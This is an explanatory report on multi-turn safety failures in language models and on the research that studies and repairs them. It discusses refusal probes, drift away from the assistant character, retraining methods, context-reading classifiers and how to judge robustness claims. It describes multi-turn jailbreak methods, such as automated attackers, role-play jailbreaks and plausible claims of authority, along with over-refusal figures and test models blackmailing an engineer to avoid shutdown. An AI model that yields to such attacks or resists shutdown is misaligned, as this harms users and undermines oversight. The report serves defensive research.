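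Harm is harder to detect when it is spread over separate chats, because the model can't read the earlier ones. OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short notes about earlier chats when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases, the notes and related training raised GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm, but the company doesn't give the starting rates.

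### The model's own earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies were all helpful, they may serve as examples of how the assistant behaves and make another helpful reply more likely. Earlier refusals should then make a helpful reply less likely, as one of Scale's testers noticed with LAT.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one at Scale, studied this more systematically in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. An automated attacker held conversations of up to seven turns with five models from 2024 and early 2025. On 50 HarmBench goals, its attack success rate ranged from 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

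Another experiment kept the final request fixed and changed the history before it. Shuffling the earlier turns, cutting some of them or inserting a refusal all made the model comply less often. A refusal had the most effect when it came late in the conversation or replaced the first turn. Since the final request never changed, this is good evidence that the history itself affects the outcome. However, keeping the last two parts of the history produced less compliance than keeping only the last one, which doesn't fit a simple build-up of cooperation.

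They also measured how much the ASR depended on the conversation history. On 100 goals from another benchmark, the attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B 94% of the time. When the attacker sent each message separately, without the history, the ASR fell by 25.5%. Whether that means percentage points or a relative change, the attack still succeeded on roughly 70% of the goals. Rewording and repeated tries therefore seem to account for most of its success on this model, and the history for a smaller but substantial part.

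Li, Zhang and colleagues tracked a direction in Llama 3 8B's internal state that earlier research had linked to refusal. A higher score along this direction means that the model's internal state more closely resembles its state when it refuses.

| Input | Score on the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 of the attack | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.01 |

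They describe this as a steady decline driven by the model's earlier replies, but 94% of the drop had happened by the end of the first turn, when the model had hardly any replies of its own to be influenced by. The attacker's framing of the request must have caused most of the drop. They also point out that harmless technical and creative conversations score low on this direction, so a low score doesn't by itself mean the model's safety has failed.

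Their attacker also had an unusual advantage. When the model refused, the software replaced the refusal in the history with a harmless reply the model had never written. This helps isolate the effect of refusals, but an ordinary user of a chat window can't rewrite the model's side of the conversation, so the success rates are weak evidence of what such a user could achieve.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested in two ways whether the model treats its earlier replies as its own or just as more text. When they put the whole history into a single user message, the probe results were nearly identical, which suggests that who appears to have written the text makes little difference. When they stopped the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies, the harm signal rose in some conversations and hardly changed in others. The content of the earlier replies can therefore matter, but in some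 attacks the user's messages probably have most of the influence.

A developer could test whether its model's earlier replies led to a harmful final answer by replacing those replies with neutral ones and leaving every user message unchanged. If the model still gives the harmful answer, its earlier replies were not the main cause.

### Drift away from the assistant character

Before safety training, a language model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Further training gives it a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and other researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied whether models lose this character during conversations.

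Researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average internal representation of the roles from that of the default assistant. They called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis and could use it to measure how close any reply was to the assistant's usual character.

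Next, other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing. They drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or explored whether AI is conscious, even though the simulated users were not attempting a jailbreak.

To test whether drifting from the assistant character makes harmful replies more likely, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation (the correlation squared). The role also mattered, since the model gave more harmful replies as a demon than as an angel,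 though both were about equally far from the assistant.

They then intervened directly, by preventing the model's internal state from moving too far from the assistant. With the axis $v$ scaled to length 1 and a minimum score $\tau$, they changed each internal state $h$ to

$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 10 and a state scores 6, the minimum is −4, so the formula adds $4v$ and raises the score to 10. A state that already scores 12 is unchanged. Applying the formula to Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. It also helped in a conversation where Llama had drifted into encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

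This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's position and its behaviour changed too. However, the 60% figure comes from attacks that assigned a role and then asked one question. It supports a link between character and harm, but we can learn little from it about whether long conversations cause the drift.

Another of their results suggests that length may not be the main cause. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. If drift built up steadily, the model's earlier position should have mattered more. The models may simply have been responding to messages that became more emotional or philosophical. Sending those later messages in new chats would help to settle this. If a model still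 moved just as far from its usual character, the earlier conversation would not have been necessary.

### Failures without an attacker

Some of the most important evidence comes from users who were not trying to bypass safeguards. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

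OpenAI gave no figures and did not explain the cause, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, and OpenAI had access to far more long conversations than any outside researcher. Adversarial tests alone might never have revealed the problem, because testers work from lists of harmful goals and these users had none.

Harm hidden in innocent messages can't explain the later failure in the hotline example, because the user had stated the danger openly and the model had responded well. The cause could be too little training on long conversations, the model's own earlier replies, or the kind of drift that Lu and colleagues saw in therapy-like conversations. The first mention of suicide may also simply have dropped out of the text the model was reading.

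OpenAI has since estimated that an updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across a range of sensitive subjects. According to The Decoder, the company also put the model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. The remaining failures could still affect many people, given how many use ChatGPT.

### Whether more multi-turn training data would suffice

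The explanations have different implications for a developer who plans to collect more conversations and train on them in the usual way.

| Explanation | Would more multi-turn data suffice? |
|---|---|
| Too few conversations in safety training | Yes, if the new examples include requests whose harm depends on earlier text. Competing objectives would remain, because they come from what the training rewards. |
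| Refusal in the first words of a reply | No, if every new example still refuses at the start. The model also needs to learn to stop partway through. |
| Harm spread over harmless messages | Only if the labels take the whole conversation into account. It would not help with harm spread over separate chats, or if the model recognizes the harm and answers anyway. |
| The model's own earlier replies | Only if the histories resemble the new model's own conversations, including those in which it has already gone too far. |
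| Drift away from the assistant character | Probably not, if the new examples are all attacks. The drift occurred in conversations with no harmful request to refuse. |

A larger number of suitable conversations would be enough only under the first explanation, and even then Wei and colleagues doubted that scale alone would work. They argued that larger models also gain new abilities, which their safety training may not cover.

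The benefit of training on multi-turn conversations can depend heavily on the training method. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of conversations with several methods. Before this training, an average of 59.9% of its replies were safe across five multi-turn tests. Afterwards, the average ranged from 60.6% with the least effective method to 92.9% with the best of their own. The safest model also refused 21.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 10.0%. The multi-turn tests replayed fixed scripts, so an adaptive attacker might do better against all of these models.

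## Repairing a model that fails in conversation

A developer whose model fails in conversation can retrain the model or put safeguards around it. Retraining changes what the model writes, so it suits failures where the user needs a better reply rather than no reply, such as a poor answer late in a conversation about suicide. The repair stays in the model when people download the weights, although they may be able to train it away. But retraining is slow and can change other behaviour, so the developer has to repeat its earlier tests.

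A company can add or update a safeguard classifier without changing the model. Classifiers suit narrow subjects where one mistake could be very serious, such as biological weapons. They can block a bad reply but can't write a good one, and anyone running a private copy of the model can leave them out. A company can also combine the two repairs, using a classifier to block a newly discovered failure while it retrains the model.

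### Where the correction goes

To turn a failed conversation into a training example, someone has to decide which reply was wrong and what the model should have written instead. The training input is then everything before that reply. In the theatre-trip conversation, each of the tutoring bot's six hints was acceptable on its own, so it isn't obvious which one to correct.

The third reply, where the bot supplies 120 instead of asking the pupil to work out 20 × 6, is probably the best one to correct. Correcting the sixth would teach the bot to stop only after it has given almost everything away, and correcting the first would teach it not to explain that the cost is the tickets plus the fee, even though that explanation is good tutoring.

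The person writing the correction can see how the conversation ended, but the bot's reply in turn 3 can depend only on what came before it. If every training conversation that reaches a third request for help ends badly, the bot may learn to stop helping at the third request. The developer therefore also needs harmless conversations of similar length that start in much the same way, with a helpful reply marked as preferred.

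The published repairs include harmless training material that only loosely matches the harmful conversations. Guo and colleagues took their 3,000 harmless prompts from UltraChat, a general collection of dialogues. For XGuard-Train, a larger dataset, the harmless material came from a general instruction-following mix. Neither method specifically teaches the model to tell a harmful conversation from a harmless one that resembles it.

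### MTSA and the reward for later turns

MTSA scores each reply by how the conversation continues after it, so no one has to choose the right turn by hand. It trains the tester and the target alternately so that the tester keeps probing the latest version of the target for failures.

Guo and colleagues trained a tester model on 100 example conversations, then ran three rounds of testing and training. In each round, the tester exchanged messages with the target model for up to five turns about each of 600 harmful goals. When the target gave a harmful reply, the researchers obtained a safer alternative, in the first round by giving the target a safety instruction and in later rounds by sampling it again. They continued the conversation separately from each of the two replies, and a reward model scored both endings for harmlessness and helpfulness. They then trained the target on these pairs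 and on harmless prompts, and trained the tester on its own more and less successful messages.

Write $s$ for the conversation so far, $r$ and $r'$ for the two replies, and $e$ and $e'$ for the complete conversations that follow from them. The loss for the target is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r' \mid s)}\right] - \big[R(e)-R(e')\big]\right)^2$$

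where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the model before and after the update, $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ controls how far the model moves. This step comes from Gao and colleagues' work on multi-turn training.

Suppose that in turn 3 of the theatre-trip conversation, $r$ asks the pupil to try 20 × 6 and $r'$ gives 120. The conversation that follows $r$ ends with the pupil doing the work and scores 0.9. The one that follows $r'$ ends with the bot having done it and scores 0.2. Before the update both logarithms are zero, so the loss is $(0-0.7)^2 = 0.49$. With $\eta = 1$, the loss reaches zero when the logarithms differ by 0.7. At that point the probability of $r$ relative to $r'$ has grown by a factor of $e^{0.7}$, or about two. The training signal came from how the conversations ended, so nobody had to label the hint of 120 as harmful. With standard direct preference optimization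 (DPO), an annotator would have had to spot the problem in turn 3.

A single continuation is a noisy signal, since a careless reply may lead to a good ending by chance. The signal also depends on a reward model that can detect gradual harm across the complete conversation. If it checked only for openly harmful text, the tutoring bot's two endings would get similar scores, and the bot would learn nothing from the loss.

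The table gives the results for two small models from 2023 after three rounds. Lower is better except on MT-Bench, which measures helpfulness.

| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | Zephyr 7B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the final tester | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| CoSafe, a fixed multi-turn test | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| BeaverTails, a single-turn test | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
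| MT-Bench | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| XSTest, over-refusal | 0.283 | 0.231 | 0.340 | 0.252 |

The multi-turn repair also helped on single questions. MART, the earlier single-turn method, left Zephyr with an attack success rate (ASR) of 48.5% against the same tester. That comparison favours MTSA because its target had trained against earlier versions of this tester. MTSA kept some of its advantage on CoSafe, which neither method trained on, with an ASR of 18.8% compared with 26.8% for MART.

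Guo and colleagues report conflicting over-refusal figures. Their XSTest scores show both models refusing fewer harmless requests after the repair, but they write in the text that the over-refusal rate rose by 5.62%. Even an increase of that size would be a small drawback given the safety gain, but a developer can't tell from the paper whether to expect a rise or a fall. XSTest also covers only first replies, so neither figure shows whether the repaired model refuses more harmless requests in turn 4.

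The ASR also leaves out partial failures, because GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. In a sample conversation with the repaired Zephyr, the four replies scored 1, 3, 2 and 3. The model was still partly engaging with the request, but the conversation counted as a successful defence.

The cost was moderate. MTSA used 2,158 tokens for training and for generating the continuations, compared with 1,792 for training on the last turn alone, an increase of 20%. (The paper puts it at 16.96%, which is the difference as a share of the larger number.)

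The five-turn limit may matter more. When Guo and colleagues let the final tester continue to eight turns, its messages drew the most harmful replies in turn 3 and became steadily less effective afterwards. The target had therefore trained against a tester that was most effective in early turns, which did little to prepare it for a patient user in turn 20.

### XGuard-Train and MUSE

A simpler repair is to collect failed conversations once and train on them. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, introduced XGuard-Train, a public dataset of 30,000 conversations built from 10,000 harmful goals in 13 categories. They replaced the harmful replies with refusals where the attack had succeeded. The conversations average 5.1 turns, slightly fewer than the human jailbreaks that Scale AI collected.

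The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a general instruction mix, with and without 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. Their own automated attack succeeded on 80.5% of harmful goals with the general mix alone, and on 22.6% with XGuard-Train added. When they gave the attacker more turns, retries and alternative plans, its success rate on the repaired model rose to 52.2%. A buyer who read only the lower figure would overestimate how well the repair holds up against a persistent attacker.

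The side effects differed between models. On XSTest, Llama's error rate in deciding whether to refuse rose from 24.0% to 28.0%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 34.9% to 27.8%. Qwen's accuracy on a test of school mathematics dropped from 70% to 63%. Repairing it with SafeMTData, an older dataset of failed conversations, cut that accuracy to 33%. Repair can therefore weaken abilities unrelated to the repair data.

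Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, looked more closely at where to put the correction. Their defence corrects the final harmful reply and also risky replies in the middle of a conversation. To find these, a tester tries many continuations from each point. The risk of a reply is

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{continuations that end in a jailbreak}}{\text{continuations tried}}$$

If 14 of 20 continuations from the tutoring bot's third hint end with the homework done, the risk is 70%. When the risk is above a threshold, a model writes a safer reply for that turn, and the pair goes into ordinary DPO training. (The paper gives the threshold as 5, which a share can never reach, so it is unclear what cut-off they used.)

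| Model | Attack | Before repair | Ordinary DPO | With middle turns corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | The one used to create the data | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack, an older multi-turn method | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | The one used to create the data | 44.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | The one used to create the data | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |

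Most of the improvement came from ordinary DPO. Correcting the middle turns as well usually lowered the attack success rate by only a few more percentage points. If the test covered 200 goals, as seems likely from the rates, the difference between 3.5% and 1.5% is only four conversations. The exception is ActorAttack on Qwen, where it lowered the rate by a further 24 points.

All the training conversations came from attacks on Llama 3 8B. Training on them also repaired the larger Llama well, but Qwen, which comes from a different developer, still failed on almost half the goals. This fits the earlier warning about training on another model's conversations. A developer that downloads a public dataset of failures will probably see less improvement than one that collects failures from its own model.

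Yan and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious gap because their method could cause it. The model that writes the safer replies has access to the attacker's final goal, which the deployed model will not have in the middle of a conversation. These replies may therefore teach the deployed model to respond too cautiously to ordinary questions. Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score fell from 7.14 to 6.71, but the drop could have causes other than over-refusal.

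### Whether repairs generalize

A repair has limited value if it works only on conversations like those in its training data. The next table shows each repair's effect on the attack that supplied its training data and on a different attack.

| Training data | Model | ASR on the attack behind the data | ASR on a different attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA | Zephyr 7B | 74.5% → 23.5% | 43.5% → 12.5% |
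| XGuard-Train | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5% → 22.6% | 44.0% → 18.9% |
| MUSE | Llama 3 8B | 36.0% → 1.5% | 14.0% → 1.0% |
| SafeMTData | Llama 3 8B | 79.0% → 21.4% | 85.5% → 91.8% |

MTSA, XGuard-Train and MUSE each seem to generalize to a different attack, but in all three cases that attack was ActorAttack, which had been the weaker one even before the repair. Training on SafeMTData, which came from ActorAttack, gave no protection against a newer and stronger attack by Rahman and colleagues. Someone who tested the trained model only with ActorAttack would have seen the ASR fall by almost three quarters and concluded that the repair had worked.

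MTSA's test was also not fully independent of its training. The tester learned tactics that Guo and colleagues had sorted from existing multi-turn attacks, so ActorAttack may not have been entirely new to the target. The training goals included 317 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public collection, and the 200 test goals also came from AdvBench. Even if no request appeared in both sets, the test subjects were familiar from training.

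The clearest evidence on this problem comes from a different kind of failure, the misbehaviour of models acting as agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the company's harmlessness training consisted of chat without software tools. That training was enough for chat, but the good behaviour did not carry over to agents. Training a model on single messages and deploying it in conversation creates the same kind of mismatch between training and use.

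The most direct repair was to train the model on situations like the test. Training on about 10,000 examples of proper behaviour reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also gave good ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data brought it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not improve the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. Yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received the training.

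A dataset much less similar to the test worked better. In its examples, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. With 3 million tokens of this data, Anthropic matched the test result that had required about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the replies. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

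These experiments were about misconduct by agents, not jailbreaks in chat, and Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the problem is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one specific jailbreak. A developer therefore has to judge whether a failed conversation shows a narrow fault or a general weakness. A failure caused by one unusual phrase is probably narrow. A bot that doesn't keep track of what its hints reveal in combination has a general weakness, and training it on more examples about theatre tickets is unlikely to fix that.

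Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from inside one company rather than a measurement, but Anthropic has tried more such repairs than most. The same repair can also generalize differently in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

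Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases like those in the test can remove the warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place. After such a repair, the model should do well on the original test whether the weakness is gone or merely hidden. To find out which, the developer has to test the model on kinds of conversations that were kept out of training.

A developer should test a repaired model on kinds of conversation that were left out of its training. If a tutoring bot trains on six-turn requests for help with arithmetic, testing it on another hundred such requests will mainly show that it learned the pattern. Its developer could instead hold out conversations about geometry, conversations in which pupils submit wrong answers and ask for corrections, and conversations of 20 turns. For a general chatbot, the held-out kinds might include an attack method, a language,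 a subject, and conversations with users in distress who are not attacking the model. The developer should also measure over-refusal on harmless conversations of these held-out kinds.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a developer tries ten repairs and keeps the one with the best held-out score, the choice has begun to fit the repair to that test, even though the model never trained on it. This may happen faster now that models can produce repairs much more easily and try hundreds of them against the same tests. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models by itself, and it improved the target benchmarks for all 10 kinds of failure it worked on without reducing capabilities. A sensible precaution is to keep one set of conversations that nobody uses until the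 final check.

### Classifiers that read the context

A safeguard classifier has its own version of the single-turn assumption, which depends on how much text it reads.

| What the classifier reads | Harm it can recognize | Result for the tutoring bot |
|---|---|---|
| One message | An openly harmful request or reply | Every hint passes |
| One exchange | A reply that is harmful only as an answer to that question | Every hint passes |
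| The conversation so far | Harm that builds up over several turns | It could stop the bot around the third or fourth hint |
| Several of a user's conversations | Harm spread over separate chats | It could notice a pupil who opens a new chat for every step |

Anthropic's earlier safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read the reply in isolation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation that led to it. The classifier checks the prompt first, then reads the reply in small batches as the model writes and can stop it partway. It can therefore catch harmful content that appears later in a reply, which refusal training can miss when it acts mainly on the first words.

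Reading more text costs more, so the later versions work in two stages. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If the cheap stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive stage costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

In the first two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic, so the average was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The final version screens with a probe that reuses numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its reply. The probe adds almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction.

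| System | Cost compared with the earlier safeguards | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming attempts | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Anthropic says the final system needs about 1% more computing, compared with almost 24% more for the safeguards it first published.

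 The cost figures are convincing, but the counts of weaknesses are small. At the earlier safeguards' rate, red-teamers would expect to find $\lambda = 3.7$ weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding one or none would still be

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 12\%$$

if the attempts were independent. The final system is probably stronger than the earlier one, but a count of one can't establish by how much. Cunningham and colleagues also report that no attack on it got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions in about 1,700 hours of testing. The results pool attempts of every length, so they don't show how well the classifier recognizes harm that builds up over many turns.

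When Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. In a test on roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks. A live attacker might get past it more often, because they could adapt to its responses.

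Training the probe, like correcting the tutoring bot, required deciding which part of a harmful exchange to blame. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin identically. Ordinary training would push the probe to estimate a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each position $t$ in proportion to $e^{z_t/\tau}$, where $z_t$ is the probe's harm score, averaged over 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score the beginning as harmless and raise its score only when the harm appears.

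### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

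$$\frac{95}{95+1{,}000} = 8.7\%$$

which means 10 or 11 false alarms for each true one. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, checking them all takes about 91 hours.

These rates apply to whole conversations. If the classifier instead classifies each of ten exchanges separately, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate each time and independent errors, it will flag about 1% of harmless conversations at least once. That is almost 10,000 false alarms, or about 100 for each true one. Suppliers should therefore state whether a quoted false-alarm rate is per message, per exchange or per conversation.

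A second check can greatly reduce false alarms. If it detects 95% of the harmful conversations that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. A second check works this well only if the two checks make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier gave better protection.

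The right response to a flag depends on the subject. Blocking 1,000 harmless conversations in a million may be acceptable when the subject is nerve agents. It would be much harder to defend when the subject is self-harm, because a sudden block could cut off someone who needs support. A flag could instead send those conversations to a model better trained to handle them.

### Review across a user's conversations

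A provider can look for harm spread over separate chats if it keeps enough information to connect them. OpenAI's short safety notes about earlier chats are one way to do this without giving the model every old conversation.

Repeated flags also change the base-rate calculation. Suppose each user in the example has one conversation, and the provider then checks a second conversation from each of the 1,095 flagged users. If the harmful users try again and the classifier's errors are independent, it will flag about 90 harmful users and only one harmless user.

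In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may set off the classifier every week for the same innocent reason. If just a fifth of the wrongly flagged users get a second flag, the provider will have about 200 false alarms alongside the 90 true ones. Two flags on one account are therefore a good reason to have a person read the conversations, but not to suspend the account automatically.

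This kind of review has limits that better classifiers won't remove. It often comes after the user has received the harmful reply, it misses people who open new accounts, and it requires the provider to keep and inspect private conversations. A company that promises to delete chats immediately will have to rely more on the model itself and on classifiers that run during the conversation.

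## Judging a developer's claim that a model is robust

People deciding whether to accept a model often start from a one-sentence claim, such as "this model resists jailbreaks". The evidence for that claim may come from a thousand single-message tests or from months of expert attacks, on either the model alone or a product that adds classifiers. Developers put most of this evidence in the system card, but they differ in what they include.

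### What developers publish

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reports single-turn and multi-turn tests separately, with about eight pages on the first and seven on the second. It also adds new, harder safety tests to the standard ones. The single-turn tests include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so a reader can check for over-refusal in response to a single message. A buyer should ask separately about over-refusal later in a conversation, such as in turn 6.

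Anthropic's figures for conversations about suicide and self-harm show why it matters to separate single-turn results from multi-turn ones. Three of its models responded appropriately to nearly all single messages involving clear risk, but the results for longer conversations were very different.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
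| Multi-turn conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Older conversations that the model takes over partway | 36% | 73% | 91% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would think the three models were about equally safe, with Sonnet 4.5 very slightly ahead. The scenarios differ from row to row, so the table can't show how much of the drop comes from the extra turns. Comparing models within a row is more reliable than comparing across rows.

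Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. On the severity scale that Anthropic drafted in July, "critical" is the highest of five levels, above "high". If the card uses that scale, the statement would still allow for several high-severity jailbreaks. Anthropic also describes the model's results on its standard safety tests as mixed compared with its predecessor's. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, from November, the blogger thezvi noticed lower scores on some of the same measures in the next release. Most scores were still very high, and thezvi suspects that the model was often right and the scoring rubric wrong.

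OpenAI's public safety evaluations hub includes multi-turn results, some from tests of whether a model keeps to a company's instructions when a user pushes against them. A buyer should ask whether the tests behind GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreaks included longer conversations, and how many turns those had. Google assesses Gemini's content safety and its advanced capabilities separately, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The buyer also needs to know whether red-teamers in those assessments could continue a conversation after the model's first reply.

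Even a detailed card may not explain why its results support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why they think their results on dangerous-capability tests indicate safety. Reports of jailbreak tests can have the same gap. A developer that reports a multi-turn attack success rate (ASR) of 11% still has to explain why 11% is low enough for the product. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A company without a threshold can decide that its ASR is acceptable after seeing the result.

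### The tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other

In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for traits including sycophancy and willingness to help with misuse, and OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included jailbreaks. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, so the results apply to the models rather than the finished products.

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 questions that its policies prohibit and tried each in about 20 variations, such as a translation or added distracting instructions. An automatic judge gave each reply a badness score from 0 to 1. OpenAI then reported

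$$\text{Goodness@0.1} = 1 - \text{average badness of the worst 10\% of attempts}$$

This measure reflects the risk from a persistent attacker better than an ordinary average does, because such an attacker needs only the attempts that work. With 20 variations of one question, the worst 10% are two variations. If those two score 0.9 and 0.7 and the model refuses the other 18 outright, average goodness is 0.92 but Goodness@0.1 is 0.2.

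The measure also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model handles all 20 variations safely, but the judge gives one polite redirection a badness of 1. The ordinary average falls only to 0.95, while Goodness@0.1 falls to 0.5. This may be why grading errors affected OpenAI's results so much. In one kind of error, a user asked for free video downloads, and the judge marked the reply as harmful even though it listed only legal sites. These errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models. OpenAI read the replies and disclosed the problem when it could have left its competitor with the lower score, which makes this part of its report more credible.

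OpenAI also noticed that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests in rarely used languages because they didn't understand the language. The score counts such a refusal as robustness, but the refusal may disappear when the next model learns the language.

The tutoring test is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI told each model to guide a student through a mathematics problem without giving the answer, then sent it messages arguing for an exception. The far-fetched arguments failed on all seven models. Calm, plausible claims of authority worked much better, and one of them worked on six of the seven. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on, so a buyer can't assume that choosing the larger model or turning reasoning on improves safety.

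The position of the instructions also mattered. To keep the main comparison fair, OpenAI left out the separate developer message, which its models accept but Claude models don't have. With that message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75, so a customer who used it would have had a safer tutor than the main comparison implied.

OpenAI's published examples from this test are all single messages asking for the full solution. They would not have caught the tutoring bot's failure, which was to reveal the cost of a theatre trip over six hints.

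The exchange did include conversations in the test of conflicting instructions. Human red-teamers had developed them against specific OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the user's side word for word to the other models. The Claude models did very well, slightly better than o3, but OpenAI warns that the scripts targeted its own models' weaknesses and might miss Claude's. The test also counted some correct behaviour as failure. One script began with an instruction to speak only in poems, followed by a description of a medical emergency. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain advice, which was recorded as breaking the instructions. A buyer given a failure rate should ask to read some of the failures.

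### Anthropic's recommendations

In November 2026, Anthropic published advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. It defines the subject as whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. This includes responses to people who mean no harm, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug.

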